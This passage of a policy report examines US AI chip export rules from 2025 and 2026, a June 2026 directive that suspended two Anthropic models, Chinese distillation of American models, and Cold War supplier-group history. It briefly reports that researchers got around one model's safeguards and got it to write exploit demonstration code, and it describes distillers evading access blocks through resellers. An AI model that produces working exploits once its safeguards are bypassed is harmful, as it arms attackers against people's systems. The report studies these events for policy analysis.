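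The rule's main new provision covers renting. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Tier 3 countries. BIS kept its position that renting is not an export, and attached the licence requirement to the delivery of the chips and to any later change in how their owner uses them.

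The threshold is low:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,831 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The new rule's threshold amounts to 758 H100s, which draw about one megawatt. That is less than half of what a single Tier 2 buyer could have imported each year under the low-volume exception. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than twelve years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The 2025 rule would not have covered a customer of that size, while the new one covers many who could not train anything close to a leading model. The new rule applies to running models as well as training them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from doing either at a scale that could support military and intelligence work.

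Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make the threshold harder to avoid. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", sites that share their workloads and data over a network. An operator with three linked halls that each provide 300 H100s to Chinese customers supplies about 14 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold even though no single hall does. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American parts also does not apply.

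A change of use can require a licence even if no chip moves. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s for a local bank, and the bank leaves. If the company then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the company itself must apply for a licence. A later owner who did the same would also have to apply, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to an operator that expects to need new chips every year or two. Morrison Foerster's lawyers found that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that rented to Chinese companies in the past.

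BIS will decide applications case by case, without presuming approval or denial. This is more lenient than the 2025 rule's policy on selling chips to the same customers. The leniency is easier to justify for rented chips because the owner can cut off a tenant's access.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS thought these did not pose the same threat to national security.

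The exemption could cover much of the existing demand. ByteDance, the tenant in the Malaysian forecast, owns TikTok, whose main product is a feed that software selects for each viewer, and also develops general AI models. The same chips can do both, so its landlord would have to find out which chips served which purpose. The landlord has some evidence, such as how the chips exchange data and how steadily they run, but the customer controls the software. BIS has not published an estimate of how much rented computing the exemption covers.

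The exemption also limits the damage to ordinary commerce. Without it, a Chinese online shop serving customers in Indonesia might have needed its data centre to get a licence before it could recommend products to them.

### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS said presented a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS did not publish a measure of risk that governments could use to judge whether their countries might be added.

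Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries do not need this licence as long as the seller files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore take delivery of any number of chips in Johor, whereas under the 2025 rule it could have installed at most 7 percent of its total there. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence, and so does a German or Japanese cloud company, even though both countries were in Tier 1.

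This leaves local companies in the five countries in a position similar to the one they would have had under the 2025 rule, but without a published quota or a national status to apply for. Patel and colleagues accused the earlier rule of favouring the American cloud companies, and that criticism applies more strongly to the new rule there. BIS has a reason for the distinction, because it can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But American companies do not necessarily check their customers carefully, and the exclusion does not cover the data centre licence, so Microsoft would still need one to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese AI developer.

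BIS also warned governments that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. The department may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

The same department had criticised the diffusion rule for "downgrading" countries. It was now threatening to downgrade countries itself, but for something their governments had done or failed to do, which gives a government more control over its position than Poland had in January 2025. Import restrictions would also affect far more than AI, so a country that exports furniture or electronics to the United States could lose a great deal if its officials ignore a few dishonest server dealers. The department has not explained how it would distinguish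 a government that tolerates evasion from one that is bad at preventing it.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

The November rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, so the tiers and country quotas no longer had a purpose. It also deleted several licence exceptions and ECCN 4E091, the control on closed model weights. For example, an American company no longer needs a licence under that control to sell a copy of its best model to a bank in Mumbai.

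BIS kept both the exception for companies that make chips and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new system depends on that worldwide scope, which lets BIS require a licence when a chip made in Taiwan goes to a data centre in Johor that serves a Chinese developer, or when the data centre takes on such a customer later.

BIS also restored the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Morrison Foerster mentions only the chip makers' exception as one that BIS kept, so the low-volume exception seems to have been removed. If so, buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia can no longer use it, which was unclear in May 2025. The arrangement for the Emirates is newer and is based on its own regulation.

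The effect on the factories is less clear. BIS gave them fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries where a licence is required. These countries now include Singapore and Malaysia, which Warren had named as possible routes for diversion, so a shell company there could no longer rely on the gap. In a country with no licence requirement, such as India, the presumption would still seem to depend on the factory finding out that the designer has a Chinese parent.

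### Quotas and triggers

To enforce the 2025 rule, BIS had to know how many chips had gone to each country and company. The 2026 rule instead requires it to know who owns and uses the chips, and it relies mostly on data centres and sellers to find this out.

| Transaction | 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indian company buys 5,000 H100s for Mumbai | Licence, counted against India's limit | No licence |
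| Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s for Johor | Licence, counted against Malaysia's limit | Licence, no published limit |
| American cloud company expands in Johor | Up to 7 percent of its total, with universal status | No licence, seller reports |
| German cloud company expands in Johor | Up to 7 percent of its total, with universal status | Licence |
| Chinese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to run a model | No restriction | Licence, case by case |
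| American developer sells closed weights to an Indian bank | Licence, presumption of denial | No licence |

The first four rows assume that no Chinese company is behind the buyer and that no large Chinese customer will use the chips.

The 2026 rule avoids its predecessor's worst diplomatic problem. Polish, Swiss and Indian buyers don't need a licence unless they serve Chinese customers, so their governments have little reason to take offence. The rule also deals directly with renting, probably the easiest lawful way for Chinese companies to use the best chips. The 2025 rule's quotas would have done little to prevent renting, since a Chinese developer could have rented 450,000 H100s to run models without breaking that rule.

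The new rule has the disadvantage of relying on sellers and data centres to identify who they are dealing with. A buyer can evade a headquarters test by hiding its owner, whereas a quota works even if every buyer lies. BIS requires sellers and data centres to check for direct and indirect ownership by anyone in Tier 3, but the test itself is unclear. Baker McKenzie's lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent, and the May 2026 statement added to the confusion by using both the singular and the plural. A joint venture owned half by a Malaysian company and half by a Chinese one could pass or fail the test.

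The risk-based approach also responds to diversion after it has happened, and the chips that reached Malaysia before November 2026 are still there. If dealers move to a sixth country, the Secretary of Commerce can add it, but only after someone notices the diversion. The 2025 quotas would have applied to every Tier 2 country from the start, but they would also have restricted many that had done nothing wrong.

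BIS could combine the two by leaving most countries free of licences and capping total imports only where the volume of chips far exceeds what known customers could use. That would have covered Malaysia long before November 2026 without affecting Poland. But it would need reliable counts of chips in each country, which the 2025 reporting rules would have provided if BIS had enforced them.

### Objections from both sides

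Supporters of tighter controls had already complained that the administration took too long, but the rule appeared quickly after the Nvidia scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal, and The Information suggested that it might help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its content, since officials had long been working on the problem of remote access.

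BIS also said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". That may matter when companies ask how to interpret the rule, because the BIS staff who answer their questions and decide their licence applications would be explaining a text that other departments had drafted. Officials had already disagreed in May about what their own policy meant.

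Industry has had less time to respond. Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators, cloud companies and chip makers to consider whether to raise concerns about the rule with the agency, and identified the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as important topics for comments. The firm said that some changes had been widely expected, but that others had not and would have major implications for many industries.

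After the May statement, China's commerce ministry repeated its usual opposition to US chip controls. CCPIT's *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026), published by a Chinese trade promotion body, quotes experts who called the move discriminatory and expected it to harm American companies while speeding up China's own technology. That prediction resembles Glueck's and has some force for renting, since a Chinese developer that can no longer spend money on Nvidia chips in Malaysia may spend it on Huawei's instead.

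Foreign data centres also lose customers. An operator in Johor that built a hall for ByteDance now has to separate recommender work from everything else, get a licence, or find another tenant before February. American companies are the obvious replacements, since they can still import chips without a country licence.

The applications due by 17 February 2027 may give BIS its first systematic figures on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The figures will be incomplete, because data centres that serve only recommender systems or stay under 758 H100s do not have to apply.

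## Foreign access to closed models without a weights control

From May 2025 until BIS deleted it in November 2026, ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations but nobody enforced it. During those eighteen months, Washington had two disputes over foreign use of closed American models, neither of which involved copies of the weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their own models on the answers of American ones.

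### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

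Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model to any foreign person. That meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered a hospital in Lyon and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately about a new licence requirement. BIS can impose such a requirement without first proposing it or taking comments.

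The directive allowed Americans to keep using both models, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologised to customers and said its other models would keep running.

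The directive was probably not aimed at foreigners in particular. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary from an AI policy newsletter, argues that officials wanted the model off the market altogether and knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. It cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. *The Anthropic episode*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, likewise says that covering all foreigners was most likely a by-product of using the only legal tool available. If they are right, the government used an export control to take a product off the market, which would explain why the directive treated a British bank and the Chinese army alike.

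### The reasons, the reply and the terms

The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

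Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and he said they didn't need to.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. When it repeated the test, several weaker models found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the result is right, a hacker in Beijing could have got the same help from Kimi K2.7 despite the directive.

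BIS had anticipated this problem in 2025, when it excluded from its controls closed models that the best open model could match. The June letter contained no such comparison. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for one in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know whether the worrying capability was unique to any model and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard.

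The department retreated in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives the terms from Lutnick's letter:

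- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them before others did.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.
- The department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it refused harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

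None of these terms refers to nationality. The government worried that the model would answer a certain kind of request, and the remedy was to stop it from doing so for users in the United States and abroad. Export law is poorly suited to this because it restricts access by citizenship and country, and a dangerous request can come from anywhere.

Foreign users waited longer for Mythos 5. At the end of June, only US organisations approved by the government had regained access, and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its partners abroad. The think tank CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend networks and angered Europeans. Some European lawmakers called the shutdown a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

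### Whether an answer can be an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia. This second power covers any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce could use it without a control list entry like 4E091, but it applies only to an export, reexport or transfer.

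Mayer Brown's lawyers found no precedent for using provisions about a few hostile countries to require a licence for every foreigner. They also pointed out that the directive departed from BIS's long-standing advice that using software over a network is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

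Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes the argument further for foreigners inside the United States. The deemed export rule applies to them only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. On this argument, there was no release, so Commerce had no authority over those users.

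The essay expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation. If someone can collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy of its abilities, access might amount to a gradual release. The essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. A skilled person can, with much effort, work back from object code to the source, yet the regulations say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers one.

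That analogy looked stronger in June than it did by September, when the security agencies described extraction on a very large scale. Commerce could argue that the risk is no longer theoretical. Still, the exclusion for object code does not depend on how many people reverse engineer the code, and a distiller ends up with a different model rather than Anthropic's technology.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, also thought the government had a "facially plausible" case, but on a different legal argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Equipment and software for cyberattacks can be controlled items, so a model's instructions for attacking a network might be technology, and sending them to a foreigner would be an export. Harvard Law Review objected that the letter named two models but no kind of output, and did not identify the controlled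 items that the outputs would help someone build.

Both can be right about different orders. Rozenshtein's theory might support a directive that barred Anthropic from giving foreigners working exploits. It supports a ban on all foreign use only if nobody can trust the company's filters, which was in dispute. He also thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. His theory best fits a directive that would have required roughly what the new classifier did.

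Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, and the department lifted the controls a week later. BIS has since returned to its older view of network access, and its November 2026 rule controls renting by attaching conditions to chips sent to foreign data centres. When someone in France queries a model in Virginia, BIS has no delivery to which it could attach a similar condition.

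### What a live weights control would have added

The 2025 control on weights, 4E091, was unenforced but still in the regulations in June 2026, though Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein treat it as gone by then. Twelve days before the directive, BIS had invoked another part of the same rule against buyers with a Chinese parent. Commerce could have tried to invoke 4E091 too.

A weights control would have helped the department little. If Fable 5 was above the size threshold, its weights would have been controlled under 4E091. That would have spared the department part of the argument, since, as Mayer Brown notes, it had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. But Fable's users did not receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that a weights control would have reached only foreign employees who handle them, some of whom Anthropic might need to fix the problem that worried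 the government. The 2025 rule had exempted most of those employees.

The table compares the two measures, assuming that 4E091 covers the model and that someone is willing to supply copies of it.

| Case | 2025 rule | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| French bank sends questions through an API | No restriction | Licence |
| German firm wants its own copy | Exception, if it stores the copy securely | Licence |
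| Indian bank wants its own copy | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence |
| Developer's permanent Canadian engineer works on the weights in California | Exempt | Licence until 26 June |
| American in Ohio sends questions through an API | No restriction | No restriction, but Anthropic switched the model off |

The 2025 rule strictly controlled copies of closed model weights but put few limits on use of the models, and it placed Germany, India and China in different tiers. The directive covered every kind of use and treated all foreigners alike. It was also temporary, whereas BIS wrote the 2025 rule as permanent policy.

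If 4E091 had been in force, it could have mattered for models stored abroad. A cloud company serving European customers from a data centre in Frankfurt would have had to send the weights there, and BIS could have set conditions on whom the company served, much as it now does with chips. The company could have avoided those conditions by serving Europe from Virginia, though its answers would have been slightly slower.

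Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could adopt a more tailored control in the future by using 0Y521, the category on its control list that temporarily holds newly identified technologies, to publish the technical features that make a model a concern. Developers would then know the threshold in advance, but it would still be unclear whether answering a question counts as an export.

### Release by permission

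The directive came ten days after a 2 June executive order that was supposed to deal with such models differently. The order provided for a voluntary process in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order assigned the testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and gave Commerce only a consultative role. Commerce acted before any of those agencies could have set up the process.

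At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad release on about 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It reports that the administration completed its testing framework in early August and declined to publish it. Kessler's testimony supports that reading. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

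The delays for foreign customers were short, and for GPT-5.6 they were no longer than for Americans outside the group of partners. A few weeks could still matter a great deal to a foreign bank or power company if attackers got a comparable model in the meantime. The framework is also unpublished, so an allied government cannot look up how one of its banks might become a trusted partner, whereas Poland could look up its tier in the 2025 rule.

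### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation, the training of a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers, became a bigger worry in 2026 than when BIS wrote the 2025 rule. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer explained that the American model does the expensive work of answering a hard question once, and the Chinese team can use the answer many times.

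On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. American developers bar users in some countries. According to the advisory, the companies got round this with resellers known as "transfer stations", services that hide the user's identity, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. When an American developer blocked one route, software switched to another.

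Some of the advisory's claims fit poorly with the models' release dates. It states that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also states that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, when Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about eighteen days, three in June and fifteen in July. This is possible because a developer can add such data late in training, but it implies very fast work.

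China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms. The ministry had taken the same position in July about Kimi K3. In its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET remarks that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone does it.

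The technique is legal and common elsewhere. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict training competing models on their output, but breaching those terms does not in itself violate export law. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the activity might be theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments.

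### How much of the progress it explains

The advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

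The agencies infer their conclusion from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which are good evidence of how much the companies wanted the data but weaker evidence of how much it improved their models. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers and compare the results. Each side also has a reason to prefer its own account. American officials can use distillation to explain why China has kept close despite the chip controls, without implying that the controls failed. People who work with Chinese developers would naturally prefer to credit the engineering.

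A student model cannot acquire all of its teacher's abilities, and the Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation therefore better explains how a company follows its rivals closely than how it would overtake them. It weakens the chip controls by letting developers get more out of each chip, but the controls still matter because training the student takes advanced chips.

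### Why a licence or a locked room would not stop it

4E091 required a licence to send someone the weights. Distillation doesn't involve sending weights, so a Chinese company could have sent all its queries to an American model without triggering the 2025 rule. BIS had left API access uncontrolled partly because a developer can monitor its customers and cut them off. The transfer stations show how much that safeguard depends on the developer knowing who its customers are.

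The storage conditions would not have done much to prevent distillation either. The six-month clause slowed general-purpose connections but let an API that only answers questions run faster. Even at the clause's threshold for a trillion-parameter model, about 32,000 tokens a second, a service would produce ten billion tokens in under four days, which would fit the advisory's "billions". The text would take up about 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of the weights. The operator had to secure the API against attempts to extract the model, but distillation can succeed without recovering any weights.

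Detection is hard for the same reason. If a company spreads ten billion tokens across 1,000 accounts over a year, each account receives about 27,000 tokens a day, or perhaps 20,000 words. A programmer who uses a model heavily can easily use that many.

The advisory recommends that developers watch for unusual patterns, share what they find with each other and with cloud companies, and subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This last measure could harm customers whom a developer wrongly suspects. A Lawfare commentary reports that the State Department had already told its embassies to raise the issue and sent Beijing a formal protest. It compares these steps to the ineffective measures Washington used against Chinese theft of intellectual property for twenty years.

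The directive of 12 June stopped distillation of Fable 5 while it lasted, because nobody could query the model. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, the ban would have worked less well. The hospital in Lyon would have given its real address and lost access, while a distiller could have bought an account through a reseller that looked American. To keep a capability from people who lie about who they are, a developer has to withhold it from everyone or refuse particular requests. Refusal works reasonably well for requests to write an exploit, but badly against distillation, where each question may be an ordinary one about mathematics or code.

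One provision of the 2025 rule did address the student model by adding a closed teacher's training operations to the student's total. This could have brought a small Chinese model under 4E091, but only if a single teacher supplied more than ten percent of the training. The advisory lists twelve American models as sources for DeepSeek and eighteen for Moonshot, so each teacher's share might have stayed below that. A Chinese developer could also have avoided the control by publishing its weights, since 4E091 did not cover open models. Anyone could then have downloaded a model with abilities taken from a closed American one.

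## How earlier supplier groups dealt with states outside them

The United States had rationed scarce technology before the AI diffusion rule, usually together with other governments. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has set conditions for nuclear exports since the 1970s. Both groups had to control something that outsiders could not get elsewhere, prevent evasion, keep other suppliers from undermining the controls, give outsiders a reason to cooperate, and make their own members follow the policy.

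### COCOM's members and rules

COCOM consisted of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, and had 17 members by 1989. Delegates met in Paris and kept lists of munitions, nuclear items and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) explains that every member had to consent to any restriction. But COCOM rested on a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty, so members had no legal duty to follow its decisions and faced no penalty for ignoring them. Each country issued its own licences and policed its own exporters. The permanent secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

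COCOM published no terms that a Soviet-bloc country could meet to buy more. A member that wanted to sell the bloc a listed item had to ask the others for an exception, which also required unanimous approval. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what COCOM implies for today's chip controls, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write that exceptions grew to thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. The United States requested many of them. One let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve their missile guidance.

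Some members of COCOM, the Western export control group, sold to the Soviet Union without seeking the group's approval. In 1976 an American manufacturer, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because France was already supplying similar machines, and took the case to COCOM. France had never sought approval for its sales and would not admit to them, so COCOM rejected the American application.

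Neutral countries were another gap in the controls. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland sold some listed goods to the Soviet bloc and were transit routes for others. In the 1980s COCOM's members urged such countries to adopt similar controls, and Washington signed agreements with a few. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by a panel that included former defence and intelligence officials, all of those agreements fell far short of what Washington wanted, particularly on goods the neutral countries made themselves.

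### The milling machines in Leningrad

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, sought machines that could cut quieter ship propellers. NATO tracked Soviet submarines partly by their propeller noise, and a spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how well this worked. Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers and software to control the machines.

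COCOM barred the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more axes independently. Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines, with controllers from Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis machine to a civilian electricity utility, and Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controllers were for simpler equipment. Both ministries approved the exports. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four machines at $17.4 million. In 1983 Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for $10.7 million.

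Accounts differ on how the West found out about the sales. Japanese officials said a Wako Koeki manager wrote to COCOM in late 1985 after failing to extract money for his silence, while Pentagon officials credited their own analysis of a series of clues. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article by a CIA officer who worked on it, records that Washington raised the sales with Tokyo twice in 1986 and that Tokyo denied them both times. Japan admitted the violation in mid-1987, after American newspapers had reported it and more than three years after the first two machines were installed.

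COCOM had no power to impose penalties, so its member governments did. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it more than $100 million, and a Japanese court convicted the firm and two of its executives. Congress added US trade sanctions in 1988. The case also exposed how few people some members employed to check exports. Norway had six licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Japan promised to increase the number of its inspectors from 34 to 80.

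The damage the sale caused is much less certain than the sale itself. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to restore its advantage. King's College London reports claims from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used the case to argue for more submarine funding, so they had a reason to prefer the high figures. Wrubel also cites a report that American officials had changed their minds and now thought the nine-axis machines made propellers for aircraft carriers, while the five-axis ones made those for submarines.

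The sales were not an isolated lapse. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* summarises a Norwegian police report that found 140 of Kongsberg's milling controllers had reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984. Most went through other European companies, which attached them to their own machines and sold them on. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba at first refused the Soviet request but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Violations in one member country thus gave firms in others a reason to break the rules too.

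### What COCOM delayed and what it cost

Most estimates of COCOM's effect are estimates of how far the Soviet Union lagged. In 1978 the official who had directed the Pentagon's export control work said the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. The National Academies panel put the Soviet lag in most dual-use technology at five to ten years and did not think it was shrinking. But the Defense Department, using documents from a Soviet defector, calculated that the lag in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade.

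None of these figures shows how large the gap would have been without controls. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to the Soviet economy, where factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, so the country struggled to use even the technology it obtained. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* takes the more favourable view that COCOM worked "for all intents and purposes", despite constant complaints at the time that it didn't.

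The panel also thought the benefits were concentrated in a narrow range of goods, particularly equipment for making other things. Losing a few finished products generally did little harm, but a few machine tools or a semiconductor production line could help the Soviets make many more. Export controls could do little to prevent theft, although the panel thought espionage accounted for a high proportion of Soviet successes.

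The cost to the United States came largely from trade with friendly countries. The panel estimated that 40 percent of American exports of non-military manufactured goods in 1985, about $62 billion, had needed prior approval, and 90 percent of individual licence applications were for sales outside the communist bloc. Only the United States required foreign buyers, even in allied countries, to ask before reselling its goods. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* gives the study's estimate of the losses in 1985 as $9.3 billion in sales and 188,000 jobs. The lost sales equalled about 2.6 percent of that year's exports. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the report and its authors.

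The worst political quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and extended them to European companies that were helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts, and the pipeline sanctions had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

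### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its conditions

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The United States, Canada, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group was separate from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, so it could include France, which had not joined the treaty.

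Like COCOM, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no treaty, decides by consensus, and leaves licensing to its members, of which there are now 48. Unlike COCOM, it offers nearly every buyer the same terms. Under its 1978 guidelines, a member sells listed nuclear items only if the buyer promises not to use them for explosives, protects them, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect them. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, the group added a list of dual-use goods and tightened its terms for nuclear items. To buy those items, countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not recognise as nuclear powers now have to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, including those in facilities they built themselves.

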